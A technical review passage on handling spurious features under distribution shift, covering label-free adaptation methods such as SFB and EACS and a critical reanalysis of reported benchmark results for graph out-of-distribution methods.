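The removal methods are designed to stop a model from using the spurious feature S, even though S often carries real information about the label. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, illustrate this with a medical test. A positive result is weaker evidence of disease if the disease is rare among patients with the same background. Background is a spurious feature because its relation to disease varies between hospitals, but a doctor who knows the local rates can diagnose more accurately by using it.

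In the two-piece model, how much discarding S hurts prediction depends on the value of β at test time. The table fixes α at 0.2. "Adapted" is the best rule when the test value of β is known. The last column gives the remaining uncertainty about the label given both features, compared with 0.72 bits given C alone.

| β at test | Always follow S | C alone | Adapted | Uncertainty given C and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
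| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 0.36 bits |
| 0.3 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 0.65 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 0.7 | 30% | 80% | 80% | 0.65 bits |
| 0.9 | 10% | 80% | 90% | 0.36 bits |

At β = 0.9, the adapted rule predicts the opposite of S. For β between 0.2 and 0.8, S cannot improve any predicted label, but it still improves the predicted probabilities unless β = 0.5.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on Coloured MNIST. They trained with a strong colour correlation and tested on 21 environments, ranging from perfect correlation to perfect reversal. Across this range, ERM's AUC fell steadily, while that of invariant models stayed flat. The AUC of adapted models formed a U that touched the invariant line only where colour and label were unrelated. Results were similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the spurious feature was the patient's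 sex.

The method trains a classifier to predict the label and S together. It then estimates how common each combination is from 64 or 512 unlabelled test images, and reweights the classifier's outputs to match. S must be recorded for every training example. The method also assumes that images with a given label and a given S look the same in training and at test, which may not hold if the test images come from a new type of scanner.

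### Refitting the spurious feature without labels

Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), the method that Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, needs no record of S. In the two-piece model with β = 0.9 at test time, it works as follows:

1. Learn a stable predictor from the training environments, using only C. It gives the label +1 a probability of 0.8 when C = +1 and 0.2 when C = −1.
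2. Use these probabilities to give the unlabelled test examples provisional labels Ŷ. Labels drawn at random with these probabilities are right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. One can calculate this rate from the stable predictor's outputs, without any true labels.
3. Fit a new classifier that predicts the provisional label from S. When S = +1, the provisional label is +1 in 35.6% of cases.
4. Correct for the known error rate. If ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the provisional labels on the two classes, then P(Y = +1 | S) = (P(Ŷ = +1 | S) + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1). Here this is (0.356 + 0.68 − 1)/0.36 = 0.1, the true value.
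5. Add the log-odds from C and S, and subtract the log-odds of the label's base rate, which are zero for balanced labels. If C and S are both +1, the total is 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, so the prediction is −1.

The final classifier is right 90% of the time, although the stable predictor that supplied its labels is right only 80% of the time. Step 4 is essential here because without it, S would contribute only −0.59 in step 5, and the classifier would still follow C.

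β can be estimated from how often C and S agree. They agree in 74% of the test examples at β = 0.1 and in 26% at β = 0.9. Since we know from the training data how reliable C is, we can use the agreement rate to work out how reliable S is.

In principle, any C that predicts the label better than chance works. But step 4 divides by ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, which is 0.36 in this example and would be 0.04 if C were right only 60% of the time. The correction would then amplify sampling errors about nine times as much.

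### The conditions that SFB needs

Eastwood and colleagues prove that SFB reaches the best possible classifier with enough unlabelled test data if the refit in step 3 succeeds and three conditions hold: C has the same relation to the label as in training, C is informative in the test environment, and C and S are independent given the label.

Their counterexample for the last condition uses two independent coin flips, C and S, each 0 or 1. In one world, the label is 1 only if both are 1. In the other, it is 1 only if C is 1 and S is 0. The stable predictor and the unlabelled data are identical in the two worlds, but S is positively correlated with the label in the first and negatively correlated in the second, so no method can learn how to use S from the stable predictor and unlabelled data alone.

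FIIF data usually violate this condition too, because S follows C rather than the label. Suppose C is right 80% of the time and S copies C 90% of the time. If C and S were independent given the label, even a perfect S could agree with C only 80% of the time. Step 4 therefore gives an impossible probability of 1.17, which SFB reduces to 1. The final classifier then follows S, so adapting lowers its accuracy from the 80% of C alone to 74%. SFB's training penalty favours independent features and should remove such an S if it works well.

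SFB also requires knowing which feature is C. If S were mistaken for the stable feature, then at β = 0.9 the refit would reverse C, because S and C rarely agree. The final classifier would be wrong 90% of the time, and more confident than one that used S alone. SFB therefore still needs invariance learning. Eastwood and colleagues learn the stable predictor with the IRM penalty, which requires environment labels, and must also calibrate it so that its probabilities match the true frequencies.

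### How well SFB works

In synthetic data that match the two-piece model with α = 0.25 and β = 0.9 at test time, SFB scored 89.2%, compared with 74.9% for IRM and 9.9% for ERM. On Coloured MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues also compared it with plain pseudo-labelling, which retrains the whole IRM network on its own predictions:

| Colour matches the label | ERM | IRM | IRM with plain pseudo-labels | SFB |
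|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

Plain pseudo-labelling did nearly as well as SFB when colour was highly informative, in either direction. SFB's advantage was largest when colour was useless, because plain pseudo-labelling then scored more than six points below IRM.

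An ablation with the correlation reversed supports the correction step. Adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 78.0% without correction or calibration, and to 84.9% with both. Repeating the relabelling five times gave 88.7%, almost the same as the 89.0% from adapting with true labels. However, Eastwood and colleagues chose the training settings using labelled data from the test environment, so only the adaptation used no test labels.

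SFB also scored 88.6% on a synthetic dataset where C and S are not independent given the label. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be weak at test time, or that a weaker condition may be enough. A simpler explanation is that S in this dataset is the exclusive-or of C, the label and a noise bit, so a network that sees both inputs can cancel C by taking the exclusive-or of S and C. This leaves a noisy copy of the label that is independent of C given the label, so the experiment is a poor test of what happens when the condition fails.

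The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, adaptation added two to three points in each of the four test environments. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, ERM, IRM and SFB all scored about 90%. Eastwood and colleagues point out that SFB can be expected to help only where enforcing stability helps.

### When the invariant features are incomplete

So far, C has predicted the outcome well on its own, but in many real datasets some causes of the outcome are missing and the remaining invariant features predict it poorly. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared causal features with all available features on 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, models with all the features were more accurate, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least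 as much accuracy between domains.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many of the non-causal features were stable in these datasets, and that the relation between several causal features and the outcome had changed. This makes the results a weaker test of invariance, but it also means that someone who picked features on causal grounds would often have picked the wrong ones.

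Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain how a missing cause can make strict invariance lose to ERM. In their example, an outcome Y has an observed cause C and a hidden cause U, and S is a proxy for U:

Y := U + C + noise, S := U − C + noise.

All the causes and noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Predicting Y from C alone gives a mean squared error of 2. Adding S lowers it to 1.5, because S + C is a noisy measurement of U. How the environment changes then determines whether S is worth keeping:

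- If the mean of U rises by 2, the error is 6 with C alone and 2.5 with both features. C is no longer invariant here, because the average of Y given C has changed.
- If S gains extra noise of variance w, the error with both features is 1.5 + w/4, so C alone is better once w exceeds 2.

Environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS) learns to recognise such changes from unlabelled inputs:

1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the features, using the pooled training data, and leave it fixed.
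2. In every training environment, summarise the inputs and measure each predictor's error. For this example, the summary consists of the standard deviations of C and S and the correlation between them.
3. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, that maps the summary to the predictor with the lowest expected error.
4. At test time, compute the summary from a batch of unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the selector chooses, or a weighted average of several.

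In simulations of this example, EACS had a mean squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both features and 3.38 for using C alone. With only five noisy observations per training environment, EACS did worse than always using both features (3.96 against 3.34). If nothing disturbed S in training, EACS could not learn when to drop it.

Zuo and Wang also tested a contextual predictor, which lets every coefficient change with the summary. Its error was lower than that of EACS in the basic simulation (1.81), but higher when eight irrelevant features were added (3.02 against 2.15) or when the training shifts were much weaker than the test shifts.

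Their bicycle-rental study treated each day as an environment and predicted hourly demand from four weather variables. The errors were 33.78 for EACS, 35.08 for least squares and 47.44 for invariant causal prediction, which found no invariant variables and so predicted a constant. The contextual predictor had the lowest error, 30.37. On census income data, EACS scored 0.6140 and least squares 0.6165, a small improvement compared with the variation between groups of states.

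EACS can keep or drop a feature but cannot reverse it. In the two-piece model at β = 0.9, it could at best use C alone and score 80%, while SFB scores 90%.

Unlabelled inputs also don't always show what has changed. Extra noise in U has the same effect on the distribution of C and S as extra noise in S, but noise in U makes S more useful, while noise in S makes it less useful. No rule that uses only unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both cases.

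In such cases, a few labelled test examples can show which candidate predictor is better if the candidates' risks differ enough. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear regression that the number of labels needed to exploit the better candidate grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in risk. In the two-piece model, the squared-error risks of 0.6C and 0.6S differ by 1.68 at β = 0.9 but only by 0.024 at β = 0.21, so the second case would take about 70 times as many labels. When the difference is small, choosing the wrong candidate also increases the risk only slightly.

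### When invariance is still the better choice

Adaptation needs a batch of test inputs from one environment, because a chemist cannot estimate from a single molecule how often functional group and scaffold agree. Even with 64 unlabelled molecules at β = 0.7, sampling error would lead SFB to reverse S about one time in six, which lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%. At β = 0.9, SFB needs roughly 200 molecules to have about a 98% chance of reversing S when that is the right choice.

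The correlation also has to stay the same after adaptation. A classifier that has adapted to β = 0.9 is right only 10% of the time if the next batch has β = 0.1. If predictions have to begin before anyone can collect a new batch, using C alone is safer.

The strongest argument for invariance is its worst-case performance. Zuo and Wang cite a theorem that, if all causes are observed and shifts leave the mechanism behind the outcome unchanged, the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error over a sufficiently rich class of shifts. In the two-piece model, with unlimited test data and all its conditions met, SFB would match the 80% worst-case accuracy of C alone and do better outside the worst case. But SFB's guarantee depends on independence given the label, which nobody can fully check without test labels, while the guarantee for C does not involve S.

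Some uses of a spurious feature may also be unacceptable, however accurate the resulting predictions are. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that equal-treatment rules can forbid a model from relying on an attribute such as a patient's sex.

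## How well the graph methods hold up in tests

A method must find C before it can either discard S or adapt to it. For graphs without environment labels, most of the evidence that a method can find C comes from its own developers. The reported scores depend heavily on what changes between training and test, and on how carefully the developers ran the competing methods.

### The benchmarks

SPMotif and the two-piece graphs vary the correlation strength directly. The other common test sets mostly change something else:

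| Test set | Task | What differs at test time | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif | recognise which of three motifs a graph contains | type of base, or graph size | accuracy |
| GOOD-HIV | predict whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating | scaffold, or molecule size | AUC |
| DrugOOD | predict whether a molecule binds to a target protein | assay, scaffold or size | AUC |
| BACE | predict whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme, β-secretase 1 | scaffold, or size | AUC |
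| BBBP | predict whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier | scaffold, or size | AUC |

DrugOOD groups its data by how chemists measured activity. IC50 and EC50 are the concentrations at which a molecule reaches half its maximum inhibition or effect, and Ki measures how tightly it binds. BACE and BBBP come from the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a general collection of graph tasks.

In the usual versions of GOOD-Motif and GOOD-HIV, which have covariate shift, the test graphs have bases, scaffolds or sizes that are missing from the training set. Qiu and colleagues point out that in GOOD-Motif the same three motifs occur in every environment while the bases vary. A high score therefore shows that a network can classify graphs with unfamiliar bases. It is weaker evidence that the network can handle a familiar base whose correlation with the label has weakened or reversed.

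The validation graphs in these versions also come from environments outside the training set. In their LIRS experiments, Yao and colleagues stopped training when the validation score no longer improved and reported the test score of the model with the best validation score. This favours models that cope with the shift, so a user would need validation data with a similar shift to expect similar scores.

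Some of the test sets are small. BACE has 151 molecules and BBBP has 204. If half of the BACE molecules are active, an AUC near 80 has a standard error of about 3.6 points from the choice of test molecules alone. Comparisons between two methods on the same molecules are less noisy, but a lead of one or two points is still weak evidence that one method is better.

### SPMotif as the correlation grows

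Yao and colleagues compared EQuAD with eleven other methods on SPMotif. The table shows the test accuracy of some of them at each strength b, along with the change from the weakest correlation to the strongest:

| Method | b = 0.33 | b = 0.40 | b = 0.60 | b = 0.90 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.4 | 62.2 | 55.2 | 49.4 | −4.0 |
| IRM | 58.3 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 42.1 | −16.2 |
| GREA | 59.3 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 58.6 | −0.6 |
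| GIL | 57.9 | 65.3 | 58.9 | 57.1 | −0.8 |
| CIGA | 72.9 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 58.9 | −14.0 |
| GALA | 67.0 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 62.1 | −4.9 |
| EQuAD | 74.6 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 69.5 | −5.1 |

EQuAD had the highest accuracy at every strength. It lost 5 points as the correlation grew, while CIGA lost 14, so EQuAD's lead over CIGA rose from 1.7 points to 10.6. CIGA's accuracy fell even though its assumption holds throughout SPMotif, because the motif always determines the label. This comparison is the best evidence in the table that EQuAD stays accurate under a stronger correlation.

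EQuAD's lead over ERM is harder to explain. It is 21 points at b = 0.33, where bases and labels are almost unrelated and there is hardly any spurious correlation to remove. The lead is 11 points at b = 0.40 and only 20 at b = 0.90, where that correlation is much stronger.

In theory, EQuAD should have almost no special effect at b = 0.33. If the infomax vectors contain only the base, the score classifier can do no better than give each of the three classes a probability of one third. The penalty then pulls every output slightly towards uniform, which is a standard technique called label smoothing. With λ = 0.1, the largest value that Yao and colleagues searched, the blended target for the correct class is still about 0.94 or more. Such a small change seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 21 points.

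Several other things could explain the lead. In the original SPMotif, the test graphs have larger bases than the training graphs, and if that is also true here, EQuAD may cope better with larger graphs. EQuAD was also tuned over 75 possible combinations of γ, τ and λ, none of which exist for ERM. The ERM baseline also looks unreliable, since it scored almost 9 points higher at b = 0.40 than at b = 0.33, which should be slightly easier. Whatever the cause, something other than removing a spurious correlation can produce a lead of this size, and it may also account for much of the lead at higher b.

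Results on the two-class version of SPMotif from the LIRS experiments are less favourable. As b rose from 0.4 to 0.9, ERM fell from 74.9% to 63.8%, EQuAD from 80.8% to 69.8%, and LIRS from 82.2% to 71.3%. All three lost about 11 points, so EQuAD and LIRS were about as sensitive to the correlation as ERM, though more accurate.

### Two-piece graphs when S is the better predictor

The two-piece datasets are a harder test because S can predict the label better than C can. Except for the EQuAD row, the scores below come from Chen and colleagues, who developed GALA. Their "oracle" is probably a network trained without the shift, as is usual in this literature.

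| Method | C 0.8, S 0.6 | C 0.8, S 0.7 | C 0.8, S 0.9 | C 0.7, S 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, plain network | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| ERM, network that selects a subgraph | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| GIL | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| DisC | 60.5 | 54.3 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
| MoleOOD | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
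| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| EQuAD | not reported | 82.8 | 75.8 | 72.0 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

ERM loses less than 2 points when the strength of S rises from 0.6 to 0.7, but 24 points when it rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and passes the strength of C. This is close to the sudden switch that the two-piece calculation predicts. GREA, GIL and CIGA fall just as steeply, as expected, since they need C to be the stronger predictor. DisC needs S to be the stronger predictor, so it should do well in the last two columns, but it scores below ERM in all four.

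The listed strength of 0.8 for C must be a copying rate, which allows up to 86.7% accuracy on a test set where S is uninformative. If 0.8 were the rate at which C agrees with the label, no classifier could exceed 80% on that test set, but several methods reach about 84%. At a copying rate of 0.7, the limit is 80%. ERM's 42.7% in the last column is much closer to the 33% of a classifier that always follows S than to either limit.

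The second row gives results for ERM on a network that first selects a subgraph, the same architecture that Chen and colleagues used for the graph methods. When C is stronger, this network scores within a point of CIGA and GALA without any invariance objective, so almost all of their lead over plain ERM in the first two columns comes from the architecture. In the last two columns the architecture hardly helps, and GALA's leads of 23 and 34 points over this network are good evidence for its objective.

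EQuAD has no subgraph selector, so the architecture cannot explain its lead. But these scores come from its reweighted loss, because the penalty it uses on SPMotif did little better than ERM in the last two columns.

### How the comparison with GALA changed

GALA and EQuAD are about level in the table above. In the table that Yao and colleagues published, EQuAD is far ahead, because they ran GALA without repeating the smaller group of graphs:

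| Method and source of the scores | {0.8, 0.7} | {0.8, 0.9} | {0.7, 0.9} |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALA, Chen and colleagues | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| GALA without repetition, Yao and colleagues | 83.7 | 62.3 | 49.7 |
| GALA, Halder and colleagues | 81.4 | 76.5 | 64.4 |
| EQuAD, Yao and colleagues | 82.8 | 75.8 | 72.0 |
| RIG, Halder and colleagues | 82.1 | 77.8 | 65.6 |

Yao and colleagues say that leaving out GALA's repetition step makes the comparison fair because EQuAD does not use it either. But EQuAD's reweighted loss gives more weight to graphs that break the spurious pattern, which has much the same effect as repeating them, so the comparison removed balancing only from GALA. Chen and colleagues had already found that GALA's accuracy at {0.7, 0.9} drops sharply without repetition.

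Yao and colleagues presumably copied their other baseline scores for the two-piece graphs from Chen and colleagues, since the scores match to two decimals. This is common practice, but it means that those baselines may not have been tested on the same generated graphs as the new method or tuned in the same way.

The choice also affects the headline claim by Yao and colleagues that EQuAD beats the baselines on the synthetic datasets by an average of 31.76%. This appears to be a relative gain over the average baseline, since that calculation gives about 33% from their table. The average includes methods that do badly. EQuAD's mean lead over the best competitor on each of the seven datasets is 7.7 percentage points, or 2.4 points if GALA's original scores replace the two reduced ones.

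### The headline gains of LIRS and PrunE

Yao and colleagues state that LIRS beats the second-best method on GOOD-Motif by 12.51% with new bases and by 25.50% with different sizes. Both figures are relative gains over EQuAD, which was not second-best in either test. The closest competitor with new bases was AIA, which trains a network to generate difficult new environments. The closest with different sizes, at 60.2%, was OOD-GCL, a contrastive method that learns its features without labels.

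The table combines the LIRS and PrunE results. The ERM scores are the same in both sets of experiments wherever they overlap.

| Dataset and shift | ERM | AIA | EQuAD | LIRS | PrunE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, base | 68.7 | 73.6 | 67.1 | 75.5 | 91.5 |
| GOOD-Motif, size | 51.7 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 75.0 | 66.5 |
| GOOD-HIV, scaffold | 69.6 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| GOOD-HIV, size | 59.9 | 61.6 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
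| BACE, scaffold | 75.1 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 81.9 | not reported |
| BACE, size | 83.6 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | not reported |
| BBBP, scaffold | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| BBBP, size | 78.3 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 81.6 |

With new bases, LIRS led AIA by only 1.9 percentage points, or 2.5% in relative terms. With different sizes, it led OOD-GCL by 14.7 points, but LIRS's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. LIRS also probably had access to the true motif nodes on GOOD-Motif, as it did on SPMotif.

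EQuAD scored 1.6 points below ERM on GOOD-Motif with new bases. The difference is not meaningful, because EQuAD's standard deviation was 10.1 points over four runs, but the result is a reason not to expect its SPMotif scores on other datasets. GOOD-Motif, like SPMotif, consists of motifs attached to bases, so a method that removes the influence of the base should do well when the base is new.

Yao and colleagues also claim large relative gains for PrunE, which beats AIA by 24.19% with new bases and 19.13% with different sizes. Their main results leave out EQuAD and LIRS, although the paper describes both and LIRS had already done better with different sizes. PrunE's lead with new bases is more reliable, since its standard deviation there is only 0.4 points.

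### Real molecules

On molecules, LIRS beats ERM by 3 to 7 points and EQuAD by 0.6 to 2.8. It has the highest score in all six molecule rows, which is more convincing than any single difference. However, many of the baseline scores come from earlier publications, including those for ERM on GOOD-HIV and BBBP, so the comparison should be read with some caution.

Scores for the same method can also differ between papers by more than these gains. On BACE molecules with new scaffolds, GREA scored 82.4 in the EQuAD experiments, where it was the best method, and 77.2 in the LIRS experiments. The most striking example is ERM on the assay split of DrugOOD's EC50 data:

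| New method in the experiment | ERM | New method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALA | 76.4 | 77.6 | 1.1 |
| RIG | 69.3 | 76.8 | 7.4 |
| EQuAD | 67.4 | 79.4 | 12.0 |
| PrunE | 64.9 | 78.0 | 13.1 |

The four new methods score within 3 points of one another, while the ERM scores differ by more than 11, so most of the variation in the reported lead over ERM comes from the baseline. Against the ERM score of Chen and colleagues, EQuAD would lead by 2.9 points and RIG by 0.4.

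Random variation explains part of the difference, since ERM had a standard deviation of 6.3 points in the PrunE experiments, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The GALA and EQuAD experiments used the same type of network, and their ERM scores still differ by 9 points, with standard deviations of only 1.6 and 2.9. Differences in training length, network size and tuning are more likely causes. If so, some of these papers compare a well-tuned method with a poorly tuned baseline.

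Results are more consistent on the other EC50 splits, where the same four methods lead ERM by 1.7 to 5.1 points with new scaffolds and by 1.3 to 4.4 with different sizes. On the IC50 data, EQuAD's lead is only 1.6 points on the assay split, 1.0 on the scaffold split and 0.7 on the size split. Yao and colleagues list fifteen alternatives to ERM for the IC50 scaffold split, and only three of them beat ERM.

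The oracle scores suggest how much remains to be gained. Chen and colleagues give them for six DrugOOD splits:

| Split | ERM | GALA | Oracle | Share of the gap that GALA closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, assay | 76.4 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 14% |
| EC50, scaffold | 64.6 | 66.3 | 82.7 | 10% |
| EC50, size | 61.6 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 12% |
| Ki, assay | 74.6 | 77.9 | 91.1 | 20% |
| Ki, scaffold | 69.4 | 73.2 | 88.6 | 20% |
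| Ki, size | 76.6 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 5% |

GALA has the best score of the methods tested on each split, but it closes no more than a fifth of the gap to the oracle. The rest of the gap may not be due to spurious correlations. If the oracle trained on molecules like those in the test set, its training data may have included scaffolds that are new to the other networks, so a method that removed every spurious feature could still score lower than the oracle.

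On a graph version of Coloured MNIST, by contrast, GALA reached 68.9%, compared with 21.6% for ERM and 67.8% for the oracle. This dataset has one strong, known spurious feature, and its correlation with the label is reversed in the same way in the validation and test data. The molecule datasets have neither property, and it is unclear how much of their shift comes from spurious correlations.

GOOD-HIV also has a version with concept shift, in which the correlation between molecule size and the label changes. This version is much closer to the two-piece model. In tests by Yao and colleagues, ERM scored 63.3, CIGA 73.6, AIA 74.2 and PrunE 79.5. These leads of 10 to 16 points over ERM are several times larger than those under covariate shift, and are the strongest results here for graph methods on real molecules. But IRM, V-REx, GREA and GSAT scored 3 to 7 points below ERM in the same test,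 so the choice of method matters more when the correlation changes. The comparison did not include EQuAD or LIRS.

The gains also require more computing time. On the EC50 scaffold split, ERM took 114 seconds, EQuAD 878, GALA 1,700 and CIGA 2,180. The extra time is manageable for datasets of this size, and using some of it to tune ERM would be worthwhile.

### Tests by other groups

The CIGA, GALA, EQuAD, LIRS and PrunE papers have overlapping authors. Yongqiang Chen is first author of the CIGA and GALA papers and a co-author of the other three, whose first author is Tianjun Yao. All the EQuAD and LIRS scores above come from papers that Chen and Yao co-authored.

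GALA has a more independent test. Halder and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, compared it with their own method, RIG. On six DrugOOD splits and the graph version of Coloured MNIST, their scores for GALA were within 1.2 points of the original ones. Their ERM scores were lower than the original ones on all but one of these datasets, so GALA's lead over ERM was larger than originally reported on most of them.

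The two-piece results are less consistent. Halder and colleagues reproduced GALA's score almost exactly at {0.8, 0.9}, but at {0.7, 0.9} they got 64.4% where Chen and colleagues had reported 72.5%. Their standard deviation over five runs was 4.8 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. GALA still beat ERM by 22 points at {0.7, 0.9}. An outside group has therefore confirmed that GALA can handle a dominant S, although its exact accuracy may depend on details of the training.

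Halder and colleagues also tested the second version of CIGA, which scored below ERM on all four two-piece datasets. Even at {0.8, 0.7}, where CIGA's assumption holds, it reached 70.7% with a standard deviation of 12.4 points, compared with 74.6% for ERM. Chen and colleagues had reported 83.2% for the first version, which has a different objective, so the two scores do not contradict each other. The lower score does show that satisfying the assumption about correlation strength does not guarantee a good result.

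### Reversing the sizes

EQuAD and, to a lesser extent, LIRS rely on the spurious part of a graph being larger than the invariant part. Yao and colleagues ran a test that sounds relevant to this assumption. In the standard size splits of BACE and BBBP, the training molecules are larger than the test molecules, and they created new splits with the order reversed:

| Dataset | Training → test | ERM | EQuAD | LIRS |
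|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | large → small | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| BACE | small → large | 76.3 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| BBBP | large → small | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| BBBP | small → large | 87.3 | 88.7 | 90.2 |

LIRS had the best score in both directions, so its advantage does not depend on moving from large molecules to small ones. Training on small molecules makes the size assumption harder to satisfy, but the spurious part is still larger than the functional group. For example, if a functional group has 5 atoms, the rest of the molecule is five times as large in a 30-atom molecule and twice as large in a 15-atom molecule.

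If this weakened the infomax step, EQuAD's lead over ERM should shrink in the reversed splits. It shrank from 2.5 to 1.3 points on BBBP but grew from 2.8 to 6.0 on BACE. The test sets contain too few molecules for either change to be reliable.

The synthetic datasets provide some indirect evidence for the size assumption. In the two-class version of SPMotif, half of the training graphs have two motifs, so the invariant part is larger than usual. EQuAD led ERM by 1 to 6 points there, compared with 11 to 20 points on ordinary SPMotif at the same values of b. On GOOD-Motif, EQuAD helped in the size version, where the base makes up nearly all of the graph, but not in the version with new bases, where the base's share is much smaller. However, the datasets also differ in other ways, and the infomax step depends on the sizes in the training graphs, which may not match those in the test graphs.

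The direct test would be to run all of EQuAD on graphs with a larger invariant part. Yao and colleagues had such graphs from their ten-motif experiment, but they tested only the infomax features on them. Those features contained more information about the motif than usual, so the full method could be less accurate than ERM on these graphs.
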